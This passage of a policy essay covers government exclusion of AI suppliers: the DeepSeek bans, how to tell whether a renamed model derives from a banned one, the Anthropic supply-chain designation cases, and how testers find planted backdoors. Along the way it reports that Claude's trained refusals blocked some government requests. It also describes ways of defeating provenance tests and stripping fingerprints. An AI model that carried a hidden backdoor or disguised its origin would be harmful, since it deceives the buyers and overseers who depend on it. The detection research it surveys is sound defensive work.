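| South Korea | Government ministries | Access from government computers | Unclear |
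| Italy | DeepSeek itself | Processing of Italian users' data | Yes |
| Czech Republic | State administration | DeepSeek products, apps and web services | Yes, under conditions |

Australia and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek on government computers. Taiwan's digital ministry warned that information could leak across the border, and Australia's Home Affairs department told federal bodies in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek from all their systems and devices. South Korea restricted the service on government computers that month because of its data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times. Its privacy regulator also had new downloads of the app suspended for the public. The app returned to South Korean stores in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms, which would not have resolved an objection to the company's nationality.

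Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order concerns what DeepSeek does with personal data, so it does not affect Italian ministries, companies or hobbyists who run the model's weights on their own computers.

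The Czech Republic was the clearest about what it excluded. Its cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, and the government banned them from the state administration. But the agency exempted open models that run locally without any contact with DeepSeek's servers, provided that their source code is fully open to inspection. Cutting off contact with the servers directly addresses the risk of data leaking, while opening the code helps less because it doesn't make the weights readable.

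### China's objection, and rules that follow the data

After the Homeland Security order became public, Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry repeated the ministry's usual complaint that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues." The US government has given that complaint some support. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its tests of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," which sounds more like advertising than a security warning. GSA's March draft would also have protected American developers from French as well as Chinese competitors.

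The ministry also responded to the charge about data, saying in February 2025 that China would never require companies to collect or store data illegally. This does not answer the American argument that Chinese law allows the authorities to demand the data, because a lawful demand would worry a foreign ministry just as much as an illegal one.

Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued to GSA that duties should follow the data and not the model's author, an approach that could address the risk without judging nationality. Suppose one agency uses R1 on an American cloud company's servers, as customers of Microsoft and Amazon could from early 2025. Another uses an American model through a small vendor whose support staff abroad can read every request. A ban based on authorship would stop only the first agency, even though the second is the one sending its data abroad. A rule about data would stop only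 the second. Nvidia has an interest in the answer because it sells chips that run open-weight models from every country, but the example doesn't depend on its motives.

A data rule is harder to enforce than a ban on a named product. Someone has to find out where each product sends its requests and who can read them, and check again whenever the vendor changes its hosting. An official can enforce a ban on DeepSeek's app by looking for its name. Given the shortage of experts that FDD described, that simplicity matters a good deal, at least for the app and the website. Looking for a name works less well for the weights, because anyone can rename a downloaded model, alter it and build it into another product.

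## When does a modified model still count as the banned supplier's product?

To enforce a ban on a named supplier, a buyer has to recognize that supplier's products under other names. Governments already had this difficulty with cameras and antivirus software, but they could at least look for parts or code from the banned company. A model, however, can get much of its behavior from DeepSeek without containing any of DeepSeek's weights.

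### Cameras and antivirus engines under other names

Hikvision and Dahua, the two Chinese camera makers covered by Section 889, sold many of their cameras through other companies, which put dozens of their own brands on them, so a buyer could not identify the maker from the name on the box.

In November 2019 federal prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a New York company, with selling Chinese-made surveillance equipment to the US military and other agencies as American-made. According to the Justice Department, a service member had noticed Chinese characters on the screen of a body camera, and Air Force specialists then found stored images in the camera's firmware that included the logo of China's Ministry of Public Security.

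Kaspersky licensed its scanning engine to other security companies. ZoneAlarm, a product of the Israeli company Check Point, used it for years. Congress's ban covered such embedded code, and in 2024 the Commerce Department also prohibited companies from building Kaspersky's software into products for the US market.

For Huawei and the camera makers, the test under Section 889 is whether the banned equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of the product. Federal purchasing rules define such a component as any "necessary for the proper function or performance" of the equipment, system or service. A Dahua circuit board inside another company's camera meets this test because the camera wouldn't work without it.

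The rules require less of contractors in finding such parts. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry," which means checking the information it already has about who made its equipment. It need not commission an audit or open up the equipment. A reseller whose supplier has lied to it can therefore comply with the inquiry rule and still deliver a banned camera. If a contractor discovers banned equipment while performing a contract, it has one business day to report it.

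### What can happen to a downloaded model

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A company can therefore download a model and fine-tune it, compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, merge it with a related model by averaging their weights, or distill it into a different model. The company can then rename the result and run it in an American data center.

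Comparing file hashes finds only exact copies, since changing one weight changes the hash. A model's name doesn't reliably identify its origin either. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 fine-tuned to answer questions about Chinese politics that the original avoided. Perplexity disclosed the model's origin, but it could technically have released the model without doing so.

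Some of the smaller models DeepSeek released alongside R1 began as Llama, a model from the American company Meta, which DeepSeek then trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. A rule that bans "DeepSeek's models" covers these because DeepSeek published them. If an American company had done the same training, it would be much less clear whether the rule applied.

### How Cursor's Chinese base model came to light

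In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor did not mention in its announcement that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

A user found out within a day or so by looking at the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers. The model's internal identifier contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

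Both companies then publicly confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, which accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership.

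These statements are much stronger evidence of the model's origin than the identifier, since anyone can type "kimi" into a label. But the companies made them only after the user had found the label. As with the Aventura camera, the first clue was something a more careful company could have removed.

The share of Composer 2 that is Chinese depends on how you measure it. By Robinson's figure, Cursor's training accounted for about three quarters of the computing power. But Cursor was adjusting weights that Moonshot had already trained, so the whole model derives from Moonshot's. Under the Section 889 test, Kimi would probably be an essential component, since Composer 2 would not exist without it.

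The DeepSeek order doesn't apply to Composer 2 because Moonshot is a different company. An agency with a wider rule against Chinese models would have needed to know about Kimi, but could not have learned about it from the launch announcement.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The Homeland Security order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations," but it does not define "implementation" or specify how much use brings a product under the ban. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party implementations as a major tracking challenge, and the order's wording makes tracking them harder.

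News reports have paraphrased "developed using" in different ways. Bot Mutiny wrote of products "built on" DeepSeek implementations, while The Korea Times referred to products "using" them. A product built on DeepSeek's model presumably contains it or sends requests to it. But "developed using" ordinarily describes how someone made a product, and a product need not contain the tools used to make it.

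Read literally, the phrase covers a payroll program if one of its programmers once asked DeepSeek to fix a bug. Homeland Security probably didn't intend that. It warned that prompts could reach China and that models could contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and neither danger arises when an agency runs an ordinary payroll program whose code people have checked. A narrower reading, limited to products that contain DeepSeek's weights or call its service, fits those dangers better and gives agencies something they can look for.

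If a company trained its own model on DeepSeek's answers, however, the narrow reading would allow that model, even though it might have picked up some unwanted behavior. Homeland Security may have chosen broad words to prevent such evasion.

The phrase is also oddly placed in the order. As Bot Mutiny describes the order, the instruction on buying covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, and third-party products appear only in the instruction on removal. This may not matter much in practice, because an agency that bought such a product would have to remove it or seek an exception.

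### One coding assistant, four versions

Suppose a contractor sells an agency a coding assistant that runs entirely in an American data center. The contractor could have used DeepSeek in four ways. It might run DeepSeek's weights unchanged, or fine-tune them on its own code. It might start from an American model and train it on DeepSeek's answers. Or it might use DeepSeek only to write test data, such as made-up invoices for checking that the programs the assistant writes work.

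The table shows how three rules apply to each version: the Homeland Security order, which binds civilian agencies; Section 1532, which bars AI developed by DeepSeek from defense systems and defense contract work; and the General Services Administration's contract clause.

| How the contractor used DeepSeek | Homeland Security order | Section 1532 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | Covered | Covered | Foreign-control terms apply |
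| Weights fine-tuned | Covered | Probably covered | Foreign-control terms apply |
| Answers used to train an American model | **No clear answer** | Product probably not covered | **No clear answer** |
| Test data only | **No clear answer**, probably not covered | Product not covered | Probably no effect |

The unchanged version is easy to classify as banned because it contains DeepSeek's product. The fine-tuned version is nearly as easy under the order, since even the narrow reading of "developed using" includes it. Under Section 1532, the contractor could argue that it developed the new model rather than DeepSeek. That argument is weak if the contractor adjusted the weights only slightly, but Cursor could make a stronger argument for a model on which it had done most of the computing. Section 1532 sets no percentage of the work that a contractor must do to count as the developer.

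The American model trained on DeepSeek's answers contains none of DeepSeek's weights, but on a literal reading, the contractor still developed it using DeepSeek. Section 1532 is about who developed the AI, which appears to be the American company and the contractor.

But if the contractor used DeepSeek to generate the assistant's training examples or test data as part of a defense contract, it may have broken the rule, even though the finished assistant is allowed. If it did the same work earlier, for a commercial product, it probably didn't break the rule. One contractor could therefore break the rule by using DeepSeek for a few invoices, while another could legally deliver a model trained on millions of DeepSeek's answers.

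The GSA clause requires contractors to pass its foreign-control terms on to subcontractors, including for open-weight models. But *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that a "subcontractor" is now a firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and handles government data. DeepSeek does neither when a contractor merely downloads its weights, so there seems to be no subcontractor to pass the terms to, though the contractor remains responsible for its own compliance. For the American model trained on DeepSeek's answers, it is unsettled whether a model's "origin" includes the source of its training data.

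If the contractor kept the assistant for its own programmers and delivered only the code they wrote, the clause would generally not apply because, as Will reported, it does not cover contractors' internal tools. Read literally, the Homeland Security order might still cover the delivered code.

GSA's June draft came closer to the older component test. Its requirements would reach developers and others who might have no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The draft treated the core model more strictly than incidental foreign components. BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted GSA to remove the foreign-based restrictions on open-source components. A rule limited to the core model would cover the first two versions of the assistant and permit the one that used DeepSeek only for test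 data, but it would still need a sentence about distillation.

### Comparing the weights

An inspector with both sets of weights can test a contractor's claim that its model does not descend from DeepSeek's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University, presents a method for testing whether two models began training from separate random weights.

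The method relies on the arbitrary order of a network's internal units. In the small network that checks payment signatures, a programmer could swap h₁ and h₂, along with their weights, without changing any output. If two developers start from separate random weights, nothing causes matching units to end up in the same positions. Fine-tuning usually leaves the units in their original positions.

The basic test has four steps:

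1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random, without changing what it computes, and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle *n* times and count the number of times, *k*, that a shuffled copy is at least as similar as the original.
4. Calculate *p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

If the models are independent, the original order is just another random order, so a very small *p* is unlikely. With 999 shuffles and no shuffled copy as similar as the original, *p* is 0.001. An inspector who treats that as proof of a connection would wrongly link about one in a thousand independent pairs. This error rate doesn't depend on what data either developer used, which is useful because most developers train on much of the same public text.

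Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. The tests still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

A contractor who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the basic version of the test by shuffling the units. The researchers therefore designed another test, which first works out which units in the two models correspond. In many language models, each of these units takes part in two parallel calculations. The test matches the units separately using each calculation, then checks whether the two matchings agree. For unrelated models, they should agree only by chance.

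This version no longer has an exact mathematical guarantee, but it reliably found related models in the experiments. It also worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 had gone into a smaller model, Llama 3.2. That makes it promising for checking a heavily retrained model like Composer 2, as long as the company lets an inspector see the weights.

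A positive result shows that two models are related, but not how. One may have come from the other, or both may have come from a third. Release dates and company records would usually settle which.

Neither test detects distillation into a new model. If a contractor trains a randomly initialized model on DeepSeek's answers, the two models are independent in the sense being tested. If the contractor starts from Llama instead, the inspector will correctly identify Llama as the base model.

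### Comparing the answers

An agency often can't get the weights of a hosted model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena of the National University of Singapore present a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the results.

The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model and the possible parent and counts how often they continue the text the same way. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, because there may be only one sensible next word. So the tester also compares the suspect with a group of unrelated models, and reports descent only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the possible parent than with them.

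In tests on two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the models the method flagged really were derived from the suspected parent, and the method found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. That is accurate enough for deciding which suppliers to question, but not for barring a company from federal work on the result alone.

False accusations would be a bigger problem if few products descended from the banned model. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 products, ten of them derived from a DeepSeek model, and the test finds eight or nine of those ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The agency would then accuse more innocent suppliers (about ten) than guilty ones.

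The models in the study had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, whereas R1 has 671 billion. A commercial assistant also surrounds its model with hidden instructions and other software, which can change the answers. The method relies on a derived model still answering like its parent, so heavy retraining should make the method less sensitive.

Distillation causes the opposite problem. A student model learns to imitate its teacher's answers, so an output test might flag it as a descendant even though it has none of the teacher's weights. If an inspector could test both outputs and weights, similar answers with independent weights would be a reason to ask about distillation, though not proof of it.

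### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can also mark its own model before releasing it. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Jiashu Xu and colleagues trained models to give a chosen reply to a secret prompt. The developer can send that prompt to a suspect model and check for the reply. The fingerprints survived considerable fine-tuning.

Such a fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor, triggered by the secret prompt. It is of limited use for enforcing a ban because the banned supplier would have to plant it and then reveal the prompt to the government that had banned it.

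A host that expects the test can also interfere with it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues defeated all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful. This suggests that surviving ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict whether a fingerprint will survive deliberate removal.

The most promising way to detect distillation is to watermark the teacher model's text. A watermark slightly favors certain words in a pattern that a program can detect but a reader would not notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the pattern. With access to the student's weights, the trace was detectable with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked.

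This works only if the teacher model's text was watermarked. Someone running DeepSeek's weights on their own machines controls the program that chooses each word and can leave the watermark out. In most cases of distillation, an agency would have to rely on the contractor's account of its training data or on signed records of origin.

### American models inside Chinese ones

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on what they called malicious distillation. They said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness," as Bot Mutiny reported. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones.

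In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. Its evidence came from internet addresses, request details and similar records rather than tests of the finished Chinese models. A company that hosts its own model can keep such records, but DeepSeek has none for people who run its published weights elsewhere, so nobody could use this method to find an American contractor that had quietly distilled R1.

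The Homeland Security order, dated six weeks before the advisory, doesn't mention distillation from American models. But the advisory makes it harder to defend a literal reading of "developed using" as a test of nationality. If training on a model's answers makes the new model a product of the first, then DeepSeek's models are partly American. Composer 2 would be an American product built on a Chinese model that, by Anthropic's account, had learned from an American model.

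## What happens when the excluded supplier is a domestic company?

In March 2026 the Defense Department excluded Claude, an AI model developed by the American company Anthropic. The department objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of the model and responded with powers meant for supply-chain threats. Two courts reviewed the decision under different laws and reached opposite results.

### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

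Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work whose terms allowed offensive cyber operations but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

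In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

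The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." On March 3 he signed the formal determination, which was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

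### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, Section 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 about attacks on military systems through their suppliers. The second, Section 4713, is part of the 2018 Act that Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek, but it lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own contracts and subcontracts. Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

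| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, plus extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" the product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
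| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld, 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," as Michael wrote in his memorandum. Anthropic responded in sworn statements that its models do not change once installed on the department's systems, and that it cannot alter them, shut them down or see what officials type. The government did not dispute this, but argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

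The California court found no reason to think that Anthropic would. It read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts by adversaries, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic. The memorandum had attributed that distrust partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The court concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a hearing. The government also conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to companies to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

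The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that exclusion. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies heavily on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. He rejected the free-speech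 claim because, in his view, the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its support for regulating AI.

The California court had considered two such incidents and found them much less significant. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor had questioned a use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

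Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had criticized Hegseth's decision, while the other two judges questioned whether a court could second-guess it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" can explain why one designation survived and the other did not, but not the disagreement about free speech, since the same Constitution applies to both. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also questioned the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute, arguing that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to other threats.

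On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the government.

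### How far does the exclusion reach?

The exclusion under Section 4713 remains in force, so the Pentagon's contractors cannot use Claude on defense contracts. Outside defense work, they have more freedom than Hegseth's announcement suggested. The Justice Department told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. It also would not stop them from using Claude, under a general license, as a tool to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That restriction is much narrower than the DeepSeek order read literally.

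Contractors may drop more of an excluded supplier's products than the law requires. After the September ruling, Blank Rome lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Before the California court blocked the designation in March, one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense.

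### Was Anthropic like Kaspersky?

Kaspersky sent its software daily updates, whereas Anthropic had no connection to Claude Gov once it was installed. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to install it. Kaspersky's power over updates is more like Anthropic's control over the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block a request as it happens.

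The case against Kaspersky rested partly on the concern that Russian law could force the company to help the Russian government, and the case against Anthropic involved no comparable foreign law. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would act on its own views, and only the American government was threatening to compel it. Jurisdiction helps the buyer here, because the United States can take an American supplier to court or, in some circumstances, order it to deliver.

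Kaspersky saw the evidence against it and could respond before agencies had to start removing its software. Anthropic's exclusion took effect immediately, and the company had 30 days to appeal. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), it did not receive one of the two determinations, dated March 3, until March 19. The company received the department's decision on reconsideration in early June.

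The D.C. Circuit thought this was fair because the department had promptly explained its reasons and then let Anthropic contest them. Section 4713 allows notice afterward when an urgent security interest requires it. But in August the same court had ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, another company, before labeling it a "Chinese military company." The California court relied on that decision and saw no urgency in Anthropic's case, since the department controlled when it would install any new model.

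Neither company's exclusion required proof of hostile intent. Officials alleged that people at Kaspersky had ties to Russian intelligence, whereas against Anthropic they cited its contract terms, its public statements and its question about a military operation. The department searched its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes and did not claim in court to have found any. Officials' behavior also suggested limited alarm. Michael kept negotiating after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat," and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with cybersecurity uses.

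### Every host has this power

The America First Policy Institute makes the most general version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which holds that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

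Any company that hosts a model, whether it is American, French or Chinese, has the technical ability to refuse a use. A European ministry that uses Claude over the internet could complain about Anthropic on these grounds, and the Pentagon could make the same complaint about any company that hosts Claude's replacement. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, but a host that agrees to all lawful uses is still technically able to refuse one.

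At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Any large model can behave unexpectedly, even one that an agency runs on its own machines, so unpredictability alone doesn't justify excluding one supplier and keeping the rest.

### Would holding the weights or a better contract help?

An agency that holds a model's weights is safe from a remote shutdown or a sudden change. The Pentagon already had much of this protection with Claude Gov, so the existing arrangement had largely dealt with Michael's main fear.

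A model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it even when an agency holds the weights. The agency could try to remove them by fine-tuning, if its license allowed that and it had staff with the skills, but fine-tuning might damage the model in other ways. The agency would also still depend on the developer for the next version. It could keep using the old one indefinitely, but that version would fall behind newer models.

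When a model runs on someone else's servers, the agency's contract could require the supplier to keep an approved version running for a fixed period, let the agency test any replacement first, and continue service during a dispute. The General Services Administration's clause requires contractors to report certain changes, but reporting a change doesn't keep the earlier version available.

Such terms address the fear of sudden withdrawal. They would not have settled this dispute, which was about what the contract should allow the military to do. They also would not satisfy an official who expects the supplier to cheat. The government told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the department's contractual rights. An agency that believes this can be reassured only by tests that can find what the supplier has hidden.

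### Dependence and leverage

One lesson from the case is that exclusion powers have to cover domestic suppliers. A company that means no harm can still leave the military without a tool it needs, as the military learned when IBM sold its chip plants. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will carry out the task, and a refusal is no less of a problem when the supplier is American. The phrase "any person" in Section 4713 is broad enough to include domestic suppliers.

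The other lesson is that officials can use a power requiring little proof as a threat. On February 24, six days before the date on Michael's risk assessment, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation if it rejected a contract term. The department's rules call for an assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the one Hegseth used came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, without findings or a hearing. Katsas's answer, that the department was entitled to act on the refusal of an essential term, may reassure companies worried about their political opinions, but it offers little to those that want to negotiate.

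The concern about dependence was a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which it could have done without either designation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department make the move. The government argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but the California court noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

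Both laws require the Secretary to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. In the California case, Hegseth stated this conclusion, but the record did not show that anyone had considered any particular alternative. If courts required evidence that the government had weighed alternatives, it could still exclude a domestic supplier it could not safely depend on, but it would find it harder to threaten a supplier with exclusion over a contract term, because it would first have to explain why it couldn't end the contract instead.

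## Can testing find behavior that was planted in a model?

In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" version of Claude. An agency with that worry needs a test that can find planted behavior even when the agency doesn't know what the behavior is or what triggers it. US intelligence agencies paid for several years of research on such tests. The tests often worked on small, specialized models but worked much less well on large language models. Researchers have since improved them, but nobody can yet show by testing that a large model contains no backdoor.

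### What 3,000 clean answers show

The simplest test is to send the model many ordinary requests and look for bad answers. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of the requests an agency would normally send, the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests all produce good answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 percent and *n* is 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An agency that gets 3,000 good answers in a row can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent.

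The calculation is useful for accidental faults, which occur at a steady rate in ordinary work. But it applies only to requests drawn the same way as the tests, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a trigger phrase that officials never type.

A tester cannot try every possible trigger. A typical language model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵ possible triggers that are five tokens long. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take more than 300 million years. A tester can try likely triggers, such as the names of ministries, but finding nothing rules out only the triggers tried.

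### A blind trial with 19,264 models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a program called TrojAI in 2020 to find better methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, describes the intended use. A buyer must decide whether to accept a model trained by an outside company, and has the weights but not the training data.

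The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models for the trial and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from small malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion weights. In the image rounds, the trigger might be a colored shape stuck on a traffic sign, which made the model misclassify the sign. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one color. In another round, a patch on a zebra made the model fail to detect that zebra while still detecting the others.

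NIST divided most sets of models into three parts. It published one part, with the answers, so that research teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two secret. It used the second part for scoring. Teams sent NIST their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them on machines without a network connection, so nobody could study a suspicious model by hand. But a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see whether its score improved, and so gradually fit its detector to models it had never seen. NIST used the third part to check for this.

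Few tests of backdoor detection have been this strict, because the teams looking for the backdoors had not planted them. The trial also became more realistic. In some later rounds, NIST gave the teams only one clean model and one poisoned model to learn from.

### Looking for traces in the weights

One of the program's two main methods, weight analysis, looks for statistical traces that planting a backdoor leaves in the weights. The version developed by the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley had four steps:

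1. Calculate summary figures for each layer of a model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, along with measures of how the weights in the layer relate to one another.
2. Do this for many models already known to be clean or poisoned.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these figures.
4. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

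The method is usually fast because it never runs the suspect model. The table shows ICSI's results in seven rounds. The score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the models did | Score in each round |
|---|---|
| Detect malware | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Choose actions in a simulated world | 0.99, 0.95 |
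| Process language | 0.95 |
| Find objects in pictures | 0.75 |

Most of these results are impressive, but a detector that scores 0.99 on one set of malware models and 0.72 on another is hard to rely on for a new kind of model. The ICSI team also found that its detector sometimes misclassified models with high confidence.

With the same training data and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The team's explanation is that a small network has few weights to spare, so a backdoor requires large changes to some of them, while a large network can spread the same effect over many tiny changes. The team cautioned that other differences between the models might account for part of the drop.

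A government buyer would also struggle with step 2, because an agency that downloads a DeepSeek model has no collection of clean and poisoned DeepSeek models to learn from. The method is better suited to a fine-tuned model whose original is available, because the inspector can subtract the original weights and study only the change. For a model like Cursor's Composer 2, this comparison might reveal something Cursor had added, but not something Moonshot had put in the underlying Kimi model.

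### Working backward to the trigger

The other main method, trigger inversion, starts from the misbehavior and searches for an input that causes it. A 2019 technique called Neural Cleanse did this for models that sort pictures into classes. For a class *t*, such as "speed limit," it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put every other picture into that class too. In simplified form, it looks for the patch δ that minimizes

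Σₓ L(f(x + δ), t) + λ × size(δ)

Here *x* runs over a set of ordinary pictures, *x* + δ is a picture with the patch on it, and *f* is the model. L measures how far the model's answer is from *t*, and λ sets how heavily a large patch counts against the result. The search works like this:

1. Start with an arbitrary patch and calculate the expression.
2. Use the model's weights to work out which small change to each pixel of the patch would lower the result, make those changes, and repeat until it stops falling.
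3. Do the same for every other class.
4. Compare the patches. Turning any sign into a speed limit sign normally takes a large patch. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the search may have found a trigger.

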